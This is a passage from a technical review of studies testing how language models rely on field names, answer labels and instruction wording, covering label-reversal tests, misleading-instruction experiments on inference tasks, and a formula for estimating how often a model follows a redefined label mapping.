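Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that base and tuned models continue to behave alike. All the models do perform worse at level 6 than with the ordinary prompt. But the FLAN-style model lost nothing at the first two levels, where the base model had already lost more than 11 points. Bigoulaeva and colleagues had said beforehand that a different pattern of decline might suggest that tuned models work differently. A more mundane explanation is that training on many differently worded templates made the FLAN-style model less sensitive to wording. SampleGen had the steepest fall, possibly because it also has to write examples in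 a fixed format, which gives an unusual prompt more ways to cause errors.

They also translated the prompt into Scottish Gaelic, and all five settings scored at chance, between 33% and 35%. They count this as confirming the correlation, but results at chance can't show whether two models fail for the same reason. The paper prints a Gaelic frame with gaps for the question and options but doesn't specify whether the text in those gaps was also in Gaelic. This matters because failing to understand the question would hurt a model much more than failing to understand the words around it.

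### Do the losses point to pretraining data?

If SampleGen's results are mostly noise, the results to explain are the base model's losses. These losses are also better evidence about pretraining, because a base model has had no tuning that could have taught it to prefer certain names.

Lost information is one possible cause, but the demonstrations should have replaced much of it, since a model can infer from solved examples that the output should be a headline. Neutral names such as "Input 1" can also help because they recur across demonstrations. *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) tested random strings and ordinary words in the template and found that repeating the same template text across demonstrations improves results.

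The base model scored about 11 points lower on SocialIQA with the first level of convoluted wording, although "inquiry" means the same as "question". Neutral names lowered its score on that task by 9 points. Most of the drop there could therefore come from losing a very common way of writing a question, whatever the replacement means. This fits both an unfamiliar layout and familiarity from pretraining as explanations. The two are hard to tell apart in a base model, which could only have become used to a layout during pretraining.

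The familiarity account doesn't fit the inference results well, though. "Premise" and "Hypothesis" are the standard example of field names that reveal the task, yet the base model did better on SNLI without them. It scored only 37% with them, so its accuracy could not have fallen much. "Question" and "Story" may just be far more common in ordinary text than the vocabulary of inference datasets.

If Bigoulaeva and colleagues changed only the field names, the initial probabilities of the answer words should not matter, though they may still explain some individual scores. On causal judgement, the base model without demonstrations, the FLAN-style model and the neutral SampleGen all score 46.05%, which suggests that each gave the same answer to every question. If so, changing the field names could change a model's score just by making it vary its answers.

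Without the outputs, the hardest possibility to rule out is that the scoring missed correct answers. The base model lost 12 points on GSM8K, the one accuracy task scored by exact matching, and a change in how it ended its answers could have caused that drop. On CoPA, a two-way choice where guessing would score 50%, the base model's BERTScore Accuracy was 20.6% with SampleGen's ordinary examples and 32.2% with the neutral ones. Because both scores are below chance, the 11.6-point gain doesn't measure skill at CoPA.

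The base model's losses give some support to the idea that familiar wording helps, but they don't show that pretraining data limits which tasks a model can solve. A model could do worse with unfamiliar wording and still solve tasks that weren't in its pretraining data.

Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) develop the broader theory in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, and Tayyar Madabushi worked on both papers. In this theory, which they call "context-directed extrapolation", the prompt directs a model to relevant patterns from training, using demonstrations for a base model and the instruction for a tuned one. They say a model would count against the theory if it kept applying a skill to new cases when the prompt had explicitly ruled out help from training patterns. Neutral names don't rule out such help, because the sentences, the definition and the demonstrations can all still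 point to a familiar task. So a model that was unaffected by renaming wouldn't refute the theory, which makes a drop in performance after renaming rather weak evidence for it.

### Later tests with newer models

Llama-2 and Mistral 7B date from 2023, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the neutral-name test on newer models. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) later tested the larger question of what tuning adds. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, they compared base and tuned versions of models with up to a trillion parameters, giving each model 20 attempts per problem. With eight demonstrations on GSM8K, base and tuned versions scored similarly, for example 95.4% for the base version of Llama 3 70B and 91.5% for the tuned one. Without demonstrations, that base model led by nearly 33 points.

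This agrees with the view that much of the ability is there before tuning, but the setup favours the base models. Their 20 attempts were probably more varied, because they used a method that deliberately explores different first words, while the tuned models only sampled repeatedly. The gap also depended on the automatic grader. On another maths benchmark, the base version of Qwen3-14B beat the tuned version by 10.8 points under one grader and by 0.8 under another.

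The closest later work on names uses tables of numbers. *Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, rows from 20 scientific datasets and asked them to predict a missing value. Either the columns had their real names, or the feature names were removed and the quantity to predict had a generic label. The score was R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always giving the average. With five examples, real names raised the median R² by 0.343 and helped in 93 of 100 combinations of model and dataset. With 100 examples, the gain was 0.04.

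The cause here is mostly lost information. The column name "Glucose" gives a model information that the numbers alone don't, and that information matters less once there are enough examples to show the pattern. The shrinking gain also suggests an easy addition to the test of the Llama-2 base model, which is using more demonstrations to see whether its losses disappear.

Ma and colleagues also have evidence, much more direct than a drop in scores, that field names bring in knowledge from pretraining. In one task, models predicted how far a beam bends, which depends much more on its depth than on its width. Depth and width were equal in every example, so the examples could not show which mattered more. Across 25 such tasks, swapping the two names shifted predictions towards the swapped roles in 92.1% of 2,500 comparisons. With neutral descriptions, the models showed no preference either way.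 A general loss of fluency on odd prompts wouldn't produce this reversal.

A model may remember an older benchmark, and the field names could then help it recall the answers. The names also helped on the six of the 20 datasets that came out after the models' training data ended. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) takes a similar precaution by including synthetic datasets from 2025, whose records could not have been in the training text. It compares original prompts with versions that use "Feature 2" and "Class 0". This masking changes the answer labels together with the field names, so the comparison can't show which of them matters.

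The choice of control can change how much field names appear to help. When Ma and colleagues attached the real names to the wrong columns, almost all of the benefit vanished, and with names from an unrelated subject the models did slightly worse than with no names. Sheem, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, show why such altered names are a poor measure of how much the right names help. They re-analysed TabLLM, a model that reads table rows as text, on a credit dataset, using AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Permuting the names lowered the score by 0.066, but masking them with neutral identifiers raised it by 0.003. The drop on this dataset therefore came from the harm done by wrong names, since the right names had given no benefit to lose.

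Sheem and colleagues say a neutral control must remove the meaning of the names, keep everything else in the input, and leave the model and its training unchanged. Of 18 published claims that such knowledge improves prediction, they found one with a control that clearly met all three conditions. "Input 1" and "Input 2" meet the first. Nobody can check the second for the Llama-2 test without the neutral templates. The base model meets the third because it had no tuning, but SampleGen meets it only if Bigoulaeva and colleagues used the same tuned model for both sets of prompts.

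## Tests that replace or reverse the answer labels

Changing the field names can remove information the model needs. Changing the answer labels avoids this problem because the prompt can state what each new label means. A person who reads "if the review is positive, output 'foo'" knows how to answer, so lost information can't explain a drop in the model's score.

### One film review with three sets of labels

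SST-2 is a collection of sentences from film reviews, each marked as positive or negative. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, wrote prompts for it much like this one:

```
Judge the sentiment of a movie review.
If the review is positive, output "foo".
If the review is negative, output "bar".

Movie review: A warm and funny film with a wonderful cast.
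Answer:
```

They varied only the words in quotation marks.

| Labels | Correct output for this review | Output if the model ignores the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | positive | positive (right) |
| Neutral | foo | positive (wrong) |
| Reversed | negative | positive (wrong) |

When the labels are reversed, a score close to 0% suggests that the model judges sentiment well but uses "positive" and "negative" in their ordinary sense instead of following the instruction. A model that can't judge sentiment would score about 50%.

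The test shows whether the model can connect its judgement to an output word that the prompt has just defined. It can't show whether the model would recognise the task without the words "sentiment" and "positive", because the instruction still uses them to name the task.

To control for the initial probabilities of the answer words, Li and colleagues used each neutral pair in both directions, so that "foo" stood for positive in one test and negative in another. A bias toward "foo" would raise a model's accuracy on some items and lower it on others.

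### Results for nine datasets in 2023

Li and colleagues tested 100 items from each of nine datasets with 12 label sets. Three datasets covered sentiment or emotion, three inference, two paraphrase, and one whether a film description is subjective. Where a dataset had more than two classes, they kept two, so their SNLI items were all entailment or contradiction. Three label sets were natural (the dataset's own names, 1 and 0, yes and no), six were neutral ("foo" and "bar", "sfo" and "lax", "lake" and "river", each pair assigned to the classes both ways), and three reversed the natural ones.

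The models ranged from an 80-million-parameter version of Google's Flan-T5 to GPT-4. The smaller models did worse with neutral labels than with natural ones. The gap almost disappeared for OpenAI's three strongest models at the time, text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Reversed labels were harder. Averaged over the three reversed sets, ChatGPT scored 11.8 points lower than with natural labels, and GPT-4 15.7 points lower. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, an instruction-tuned family from Meta, fell well below 50%, and the larger OPT-IML model did worse than the smaller one.

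Among the reversed label sets, the largest model in each family did best when 0 stood for positive and 1 for negative, less well with "no" and "yes" swapped, and worst with the dataset's own names swapped. On that last set, ChatGPT and GPT-4 both fell to about chance. In a rerun on later versions of the two models, swapping the dataset's names lowered ChatGPT's score from 81.8% to 52.1% and GPT-4's from 89.4% to 58.4%.

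"About chance" is misleading because the result averages very different scores. On SST-2, swapping the names raised ChatGPT's accuracy by 1 point and lowered GPT-4's by 5, differences that are little more than noise on 100 items. On SICK, an inference dataset, the same change lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 96 points and GPT-4's by 99.

Li and colleagues suggest that swapping the labels is harder for inference than for sentiment because inference requires more reasoning. They may be right, but the models had no trouble with the inference itself. Accuracy can drop by 96 points only if a model gets nearly everything right with the natural labels and nearly everything wrong with the swapped ones. A model that could not understand the sentences would have scored about 50%. ChatGPT and GPT-4 evidently judged the SICK pairs correctly and then wrote "entailment" for entailment, although the instruction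 told them to write "contradiction".

Li and colleagues also added "Let's think step by step" to the prompts with swapped names. This helped a lot on inference, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 then scored clearly above chance on average. They were still 16.8 and 24.3 points, respectively, below their results with natural names and without the added phrase. On the three sentiment datasets, the phrase slightly hurt ChatGPT. The largest Flan-T5, Vicuna and OPT-IML models stayed below chance even with it.

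### How often does the model follow the new mapping?

A drop in accuracy doesn't exactly measure the share of items on which the model ignored the instruction, because with two classes, two mistakes can cancel out. If the model misreads a positive review as negative and also uses the labels in their ordinary sense, it writes "negative", which is correct under the reversed labels.

The share can be estimated from two scores. Let *a* be the accuracy with natural labels and *s* the accuracy with reversed labels. (In the earlier formula for task recognition, *s* stood for skill.) Suppose the model applies the reversed mapping on a share *f* of the items and uses the ordinary meanings on the rest. It is then right when it judges correctly and applies the mapping, or when it judges wrongly and doesn't:

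*s* = *f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *a*)

Solving for *f* gives

*f* = (*s* − 1 + *a*) / (2*a* − 1)

A model that scores 95% with natural labels and 80% with reversed ones has *f* = 0.75 / 0.90, or about 0.83. It did not follow the new mapping on about 17% of items, slightly more than the 15-point drop in accuracy. The gap between these two figures is larger for weaker models. If accuracy falls 10 points, from 70% to 60%, *f* is 0.75, so the model did not follow the mapping on 25% of items.

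The derivation assumes that following the mapping is independent of judging the item correctly. This could easily be false, since a model might fall back on the labels' ordinary meanings only for the items it finds difficult. The formula also assumes that the labels don't affect the judgement and that every output is one of the two labels. When *a* is close to 50%, the denominator is close to zero and the estimate is too unstable to use.

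A value of *f* near 0.5 can mean that the model follows the reversed mapping half the time or that the conflict leads it to pick labels at random. Random picking scores 50%, and the formula then gives exactly 0.5 whatever *a* is. Only a value well above 0.5 is evidence that the model has adopted the reversed mapping.

It makes sense to calculate *f* for each dataset separately, since it varies widely and an average may not match a model's behavior on any of them. Applied to the averages for the later versions, the formula gives an *f* of 0.53 for ChatGPT and 0.61 for GPT-4, which looks a lot like guessing. But the drops on SICK imply that *f* was at most 0.04 for ChatGPT and 0.01 for GPT-4. On SST-2, if GPT-4's natural accuracy was around 95%, a 5-point drop gives an *f* of about 0.94.

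With four demonstrations that used the swapped names, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 58.4% to 88.4%. Its natural accuracy with demonstrations was 91.7%, so *f* rose to 0.96. ChatGPT's accuracy rose only from 52.1% to 56.4%. GPT-4 could therefore use the swapped names, although the zero-shot test had not shown this.

### Later tests with written definitions

Nobody seems to have published this test on a leading model of 2025 or 2026. The later studies mostly use small open models, and GPT-4 is still the strongest model with published results.

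The closest repeat is *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues, 2025). Developers often build a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, by attaching an image component to an existing language model and tuning the combination on questions about pictures. Shiono and colleagues tested whether this tuning makes the language model worse at following instructions. They used the 12 label sets of Li and colleagues on far more items, 89,160 in all, with Llama 2 Chat 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the language models. After visual tuning, the versions built on Llama 2 scored lower with natural, neutral and reversed labels.

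Much of that decline could be due to the format of the answers. The score measured word overlap between the output and the correct label. If the label is "positive" and the model writes "the movie review is positive", the answer is right but scores only 0.4 out of 1 because of the extra words. The researchers found that the tuned models often did answer in sentences. The popular training set they had used, LLaVA-Instruct-150K, contains no instructions on output format. When they added 5,000 examples with such instructions, the scores improved.

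They also report recall, the share of the correct label's words that appear anywhere in the output. Extra words in the output do not lower recall. For Llama 3.1, the additional examples barely changed recall (66.9% before, 67.4% after), so they had mostly taught the model to leave out the extra words. For Llama 2, recall rose from 49.9% to 59.8%, so the examples also helped it produce the right label.

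Other recent tests come from social science, where researchers sort large numbers of texts using a *codebook*, a manual that defines each category. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, took three codebooks and moved every definition to a different label, so the definition of a march might appear under "rally". With more than two classes, the formula above is unnecessary because researchers can directly count how many answers match the new mapping, the original mapping, some other label or no label.

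The table shows the percentage of answers that matched each mapping. CCC contains news reports of protests in the United States, BFRS contains reports of political violence in Pakistan, and Manifesto contains sentences from party platforms.

| Dataset | Mistral 7B, new mapping | Mistral 7B, original mapping | Llama 3.3 70B, new mapping | Llama 3.3 70B, original mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | 10.8 | 55.8 | 24.5 | 57.0 |
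| BFRS | 12.9 | 20.9 | 24.5 | 45.0 |
| Manifesto | 3.2 | 30.3 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

(The Mistral figures are averages over ten rearrangements of 1,000 documents. The Llama figures come from 200 documents and one rearrangement, so they are rougher.)

Both models preferred the original mapping on all three datasets. The larger model followed the new mapping more often than the smaller one on two of them, but never followed it on Manifesto, which has 49 labels. Many answers matched neither mapping, including 65% of Mistral's on BFRS, so the reassigned definitions also seem to have caused confusion.

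Mishra and colleagues then tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on texts that people had labelled under the original codebooks. This improved the ordinary scores in all six combinations of model and dataset. In the tests with reassigned definitions, agreement with the original mapping rose by 5 to 29 points, while agreement with the new one changed by −4 to +2 points. So a model can get better at a labelling task without following the definitions in its prompt more closely.

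A fair objection to this kind of test is that a careful human coder who found the definition of a march under "rally" might well assume a printing error and use common sense. Li and colleagues' prompts leave less room for that interpretation because they directly tell the model to output a particular word. Li and colleagues say that people could easily follow their instructions, but they didn't test any people.

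He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, ran both the neutral and the swapped version on a codebook for political events. In their example, an Algerian activist goes on hunger strike against abuses by the security forces, and the correct category is PROTEST. The neutral version replaces the category names with LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on, and the swapped version puts the definition of protest under MOBILIZE. They averaged the results across four open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

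With short definitions in the prompt, the models got 61% of the items right under the ordinary names and scored 0.57 with neutral labels. (The second score is a weighted F1, which combines precision and recall, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable.) With a few labelled examples but no full definitions, the corresponding scores were 45% and 0.15. Neutral labels lowered performance only slightly when the prompt included definitions but sharply without full definitions, as one would expect if lost information causes the drop.

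With the swapped names, the models scored between 0.06 and 0.19 with every kind of prompt. He and colleagues warn that the instruction and some definitions still used the old names, and the swapped version also kept the original example outputs. Because the prompts mixed old and new names, it is unclear how much of the drop came from the ordinary meanings of the labels.

*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) shows more neatly that the label itself causes the errors. It tests models that choose between options, each with a label and a definition. One of them, VON, normally doesn't receive the labels, so they can't affect its choice. When the researchers added the labels to its input, without changing the model, its accuracy on classification tasks was 85% with fitting labels and 23% with labels that contradicted the definitions. They also removed the labels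 from the input of three versions of another model, LAYA, which normally receives them. The results were then identical whether the options' labels were fitting or misleading.

Removing the labels lowered LAYA's accuracy from 84.9% to 80.7% on classification tasks with informative class names. But on a test of applying policies, where the labels contained no information about the policy, one version's accuracy rose from 74.2% to 89.1%.

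Li and colleagues' finding that digits are easier to redefine than words also holds in newer models. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) tested four open models by asking whether an answer was correct, after telling them that "No", "False" or "0" meant correct. Guessing would score 0.5. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.48 with "No", 0.47 with "False" and 0.75 with "0". The other three models also did best with "0", though Qwen2.5 14B did fairly well with all three (0.80, 0.75 and 0.84).

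*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) tested all six ways of assigning the three inference definitions to the three labels. GPT-4's Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing, was 0.83 with the correct assignment and averaged 0.74 over the five wrong ones. The paper concludes that models generally give priority to the definitions in the prompt. These scores are hard to interpret, however, because their meaning depends on the answer key.

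But they define the score as agreement with the ground truth, which would normally mean the original labels. If so, 0.74 means that GPT-4 mostly ignored the swapped definitions, since a model with perfect judgement that followed them would average −0.2 on balanced classes. Their conclusion holds only if they changed the answer key to match the swapped definitions. In a related experiment with flatly contradictory definitions, GPT-4 declined to answer, which is arguably the most sensible response, but an accuracy score would count it as an error.

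### Reversed labels in the demonstrations

A tester can also give the model solved examples from which to infer the new mapping, instead of stating it. This is a different test because the model must first detect that the labels are unusual. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues gave models 16 examples per class on up to seven tasks, including SST-2. One condition used "foo" and "bar" as labels, and another reversed the original labels.

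Small models lost much more accuracy with the labels "foo" and "bar" than large ones did. On the inference dataset RTE, for example, Google's base model PaLM scored at about chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, but well above chance with 540 billion. Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that small models depend mainly on what the labels mean, while large models can learn from the examples what each label stands for.

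Answers to the reversed-label examples were scored against the original key, so a model that adopted the reversed mapping would score below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Against a reversed key it would have scored 77.5%, which gives an *f* of 0.84. The GPT-3 models never fell much below 50%, even when every example was reversed.

Jerry Wei and colleagues also compared PaLM with its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM. Instruction tuning raised accuracy with the labels "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. But with reversed labels, Flan-PaLM's accuracy never fell below chance, whereas PaLM's fell as low as 31%. Instruction tuning apparently made the models better at learning new labels and more likely to use familiar ones in their ordinary sense.

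Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, concludes that demonstrations can't make models with 1 to 12 billion parameters change the meaning of their labels. The study tested eight open models of this size on eight tasks, with one to eight demonstrations. Its main measure, the "semantic override rate", was exactly zero for every model on every task.

The override rate is zero by definition because it is the share of predictions that match both the true label and the reversed label. For a positive review, a prediction would have to be both "positive" and "negative", so even a model that applied the reversed mapping perfectly would score zero.

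*f* can still be calculated from the published accuracies. The table gives *f* for SST-2, where *a* is each model's accuracy with the same number of ordinary demonstrations.

| Model | 1 demonstration | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tuned | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
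| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 1B, tuned | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 3 4B, tuned | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 3 12B, tuned | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.35 |

For all eight models, the estimates rise with every increase in the number of demonstrations. The negative value for the smallest Gemma model shows that the assumptions don't always hold, since a share can't be below zero. Most of the values at eight demonstrations are below or near 0.5, so the reversed labels may have confused these models more than they changed how the models used the labels. This agrees with Krishna Kumar's description of their outputs as incoherent. But the base version of Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.65, and 0.81 on the hate speech dataset ETHOS, where Qwen2.5 7B reached 0.74 and the smallest Gemma model reached 0.81. The claim that small models cannot flip their labels is therefore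 too strong, even with only eight examples.

The prompts also made the task harder than necessary. They kept the ordinary instruction to classify the sentiment as POS or NEG, then gave examples that contradicted it, without stating that the labels had changed meaning. The model had to follow either the instruction or the examples, and it's not obvious that following the examples is correct.

More examples may be enough to make a model adopt flipped labels. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) tested this on financial news, and the model eventually adopted them. It needed many more demonstrations than it did to adopt a persona, the paper's main subject.

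Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral 7B the reassigned definitions, along with training texts similar to the text to be labelled. The model's F1 score on the new mapping was about 0.02 when the training texts kept their original labels, and between 0.49 and 0.70 when their labels matched the new definitions.

Mistral could have done well by copying the most common label among the examples, without learning to apply the definitions. The examples were similar texts, and often most of them had the same label. On two of the three datasets, under the original mapping, a simple program that picked the most common label achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that the examples gave Mistral.

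### Choosing between synonyms

The choice between reasonable labels can matter a great deal, even when no labels are reversed. In *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-Shot Classification*, Li, Zhao and Scarton (2024) studied stance classification, where a model decides whether a text supports or opposes a claim. This task has no standard labels, and datasets use pairs such as "agree" and "disagree", "for" and "against", or "support" and "undermine". They collected many such sets, with help from a dictionary database and Claude, and tested them in an otherwise fixed zero-shot prompt.

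The best and worst label sets differed by more than 0.1 in F1 score for each of three models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on each of nine datasets, and by more than 0.2 on more than half of the datasets. The gap was largest for Llama 3.1 8B on a dataset of claims and arguments, where the score ranged from 0.30 to 0.90 and the dataset's own labels, "pro" and "con", gave 0.76. Some label sets made a model give the same answer almost every time. For example, Flan-T5 nearly always chose "support" when the options were "support", "deny" and "neither".

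These prompts didn't define the labels, so the labels did part of the work of a task definition. "Refute" is also a stronger word than "disagree", and a text can disagree with a claim without refuting it. Part of the spread may therefore reflect real differences in what the prompt asked for. (The models wrote out their answers, so synonyms did not compete for probability as they can when a tester compares the probabilities of the options.)

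Li, Zhao and Scarton found that neither longer labels, such as "agree with the claim", nor the order of the options made much difference on average, although reordering a good set of labels sometimes lowered the score by more than 0.2. They also looked for a way to choose labels without annotating any test items by hand.

Their method, LOADS, uses the activations of neurons in the model's last layer, which are the numbers those units produce as the model writes the first piece of its answer. They measure how many of the activations are extreme with a statistic called *kurtosis*:

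kurtosis = E[(*N* − μ)⁴] / (E[(*N* − μ)²])²

Here *N* is a neuron's activation, μ is the mean over all neurons, and E means the average. Because the fourth power magnifies large deviations, a few very active neurons produce high kurtosis. The tester runs about 100 unlabelled texts through the model with each candidate label set, averages the kurtosis for each set, and keeps the set with the lowest average.

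This is based on a correlation. On the nine stance datasets, label sets with higher kurtosis tended to give Llama 3 8B lower scores, with rank correlations between −0.17 and −0.58. For Flan-T5, the correlation was sometimes slightly positive. The researchers have no firm explanation for why extreme activations would go with worse labels.

In the final test, LOADS labels beat the datasets' own labels in 41 of 55 combinations of model and dataset, with 13 losses and a tie. They did best with Llama 3 8B, scoring higher on all 11 datasets and raising one score from 0.55 to 0.77. With Gemma 2 9B, they scored higher on only 6 of 11. They scored lower on 4 datasets with each of the two Flan-T5 models, and with the larger one they scored 0.14 lower on two of those datasets.

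One of those two was AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. On it, the larger Flan-T5 scored 0.92 with the original labels and 0.77 with the ones LOADS chose. Flan-T5's instruction tuning had included AG News, and Li, Zhao and Scarton suspect that this explains the high score with the original labels.

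## Tests that reword, mislead or omit the instruction

In most of the label tests, the instruction still described the right task. Other researchers have replaced the instruction with one that asks for the wrong task or is irrelevant, or have left it out. If the score hardly changes, the model was probably not relying on the instruction.

### Wrong instructions for an inference task

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 inference templates in five categories. They tested them mainly on a two-class version of RTE, where "yes" stood for entailment and "no" for everything else. (They also varied the answer words, which mattered even more than the templates.)

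Without training examples, most of their models were barely better than guessing. GPT-3 matched OpenAI's published zero-shot score on RTE only with OpenAI's exact prompt, and it performed at chance with every other prompt they tried. The zero-shot comparison therefore rests on three versions of T0, none of which had trained on any inference data. One of these, T0++, is the 11-billion-parameter version tuned on more datasets.

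The table shows the average accuracy in each category, calculated from the published score of each template. Always answering "yes" would score 52.7%.

| Category | Example of the text added to the two sentences | T0 3B | T0 11B | T0++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | Are we justified in saying that "..."? | 65.7 | 75.7 | 82.4 |
| Moderately misleading | Can that be paraphrased as: "..."? | 65.3 | 71.0 | 73.1 |
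| Extremely misleading | Is this a sports news? | 64.8 | 61.4 | 63.5 |
| Irrelevant | Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. "..."? | 60.5 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| Null | (none) | 62.3 | 63.9 | 62.3 |

T0 3B did about as well when asked for the wrong task as when asked for the right one. T0 11B did clearly worse with the extremely misleading and irrelevant templates, but its loss with the moderately misleading ones was not statistically significant. T0++ was the only model that did significantly better with proper instructions than with each of the other four categories. (Its two null scores match those of T0 3B to four decimal places, so one pair may be a copying error.)

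Even T0++ scored well with some of the wrong instructions. When the template asked whether the text was grammatically correct, T0++ scored 77.6%, about the same as with "Are we justified in saying" (77.3%). RTE's sentences are all grammatical, so a model that followed the instruction would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. When the template asked about paraphrase, T0++ scored 76.2%. Webson and Pavlick checked 30 training pairs by hand and found 17 entailments but only one paraphrase, so a model that judged paraphrase would have scored about 47% on those pairs.

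Other templates had the opposite result. With "Is this French?", T0++ scored 48.4%, close to the 47.3% that a model would get by correctly answering "no" every time, so it may well have followed that instruction. T0 11B scored 52.7% on the same template, exactly the score for always answering "yes". Three of the irrelevant templates left T0++ at about chance, but it scored 72.2% with one containing a complaint about English inflections.

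The model probably gets these high scores because it infers the task from the format of the input. An RTE item is a passage followed by a short claim, so the natural question is whether the claim is true. Most of the templates keep this order, and the irrelevant ones also put the claim in quotation marks followed by a question mark. Webson and Pavlick tested the effect of this punctuation on models tuned on a few examples. Removing it from the irrelevant templates substantially lowered the scores of T0 3B and ALBERT, a much smaller Google model, but removing it from the proper instructions did not.

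A high score under a wrong instruction is therefore weak evidence that a model understands instructions, and it also weakens the evidence from high scores under correct ones. But the models did not ignore the text altogether, because their scores differed between categories.

Webson and Pavlick also found no significant difference between proper and extremely misleading templates on a pronoun task, but that result is less informative than it looks. Five of the eight misleading templates, such as one asking whether "he" married the person named, had exactly the same accuracy, 63.46%. The model probably gave the same answer to every item, and always answering "no" would be reasonable for a question like that.

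### What people do with the same prompts

Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions. But a person given a passage, a remark about zoning and a claim followed by a question mark might also guess that the task is to judge whether the claim is true. If so, the models' behaviour would be reasonable.

They tested this assumption with two colleagues in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023). They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and received 597 responses. They excluded 93 people who had finished too quickly, which left 504. Each person answered one test item, then four control items that checked whether they could do the tasks at all. The 194 test items were made from 22 of the earlier templates.

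They also fixed a weakness of the first study by choosing, for the misleading templates, sentence pairs for which the stated task and inference have opposite answers. In one pair, the passage explains that male rabbits are called bucks and females are called does, and the claim is that a female rabbit is a buck. The template asks whether the two share many words, so someone who follows the instruction says "yes", while someone who does inference says "no".

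Across all the misleading templates, people mostly did the stated task, while T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to do inference. GPT-4 was closer to the human pattern, with large differences between templates. When the template asked whether two texts had the same meaning, for example, people scored 0 on inference, while T0++ and GPT-4 scored 1, meaning that they did inference on all five items. Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.6. That human score comes from only about 15 people, about three per item.

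With irrelevant instructions, people did inference too. The complaint about inflections gave these scores:

| | Share of answers correct for inference |
|---|---|
| People | 0.79 |
| T0++ | 0.83 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.83 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 | 0.75 |

So the original criticism holds for misleading instructions but not for irrelevant ones. Webson and colleagues now consider the models' fallback to inference under irrelevant prompts more a strength than a flaw. They add that inference may be an unusually natural default, and that people might not fall back on a task like sentiment analysis in the same way.

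A small pilot with undergraduates suggests how people recover from an instruction that names the wrong task. Each student answered 32 items with the same template. One student was asked to judge paraphrase but was told after each answer whether it was correct for inference. This student soon switched to judging inference, and noticed that the second sentence did not have to cover all the details of the first. The student who got the paraphrase instruction without feedback kept judging paraphrase. Some students who were asked about grammar found every sentence grammatical and began to suspect that "grammatical" was supposed to include being true.

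The strongest model in either study is a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so these results may not describe current models.

### Instructions the model has not seen before

Models may also depend on the exact wording of correct instructions. In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) asked 36 graduate students in language processing to write the instructions they would use for tasks in MMLU and BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks. The researchers compared the resulting 319 "unseen" instructions with general instructions from the data on which each model was tuned.

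The models were Flan-T5, T0++ and Alpaca, a version of Meta's first Llama tuned on instructions that an OpenAI model wrote. The scores below are average accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Seen wordings | Unseen wordings | Loss | Loss on MMLU alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B | 57.3 | 54.2 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 61.4 | 59.2 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| T0++ 11B | 52.6 | 49.8 | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | 44.1 | 38.5 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
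| Alpaca 13B | 49.1 | 43.9 | 5.2 | 0.9 |

The average loss in this table is 3.8 points, although the paper's text says it is over five points. The gap did not shrink as Flan-T5 grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. Adding one demonstration narrowed it slightly.

A few datasets account for much of the loss. T0++ lost 11.4 points on yes/no tasks, mostly because its accuracy on the WinoWhy dataset fell from 99.6% to 60.9%. Alpaca 7B fell from 51.4% to 18.1% on VitaminC, a three-way fact-checking task. Sun and colleagues scored models by comparing the probabilities of the options, so badly formatted answers can't explain these drops. Random guessing would score about 33% on VitaminC, so the new wordings probably pushed Alpaca towards one of the answer words.

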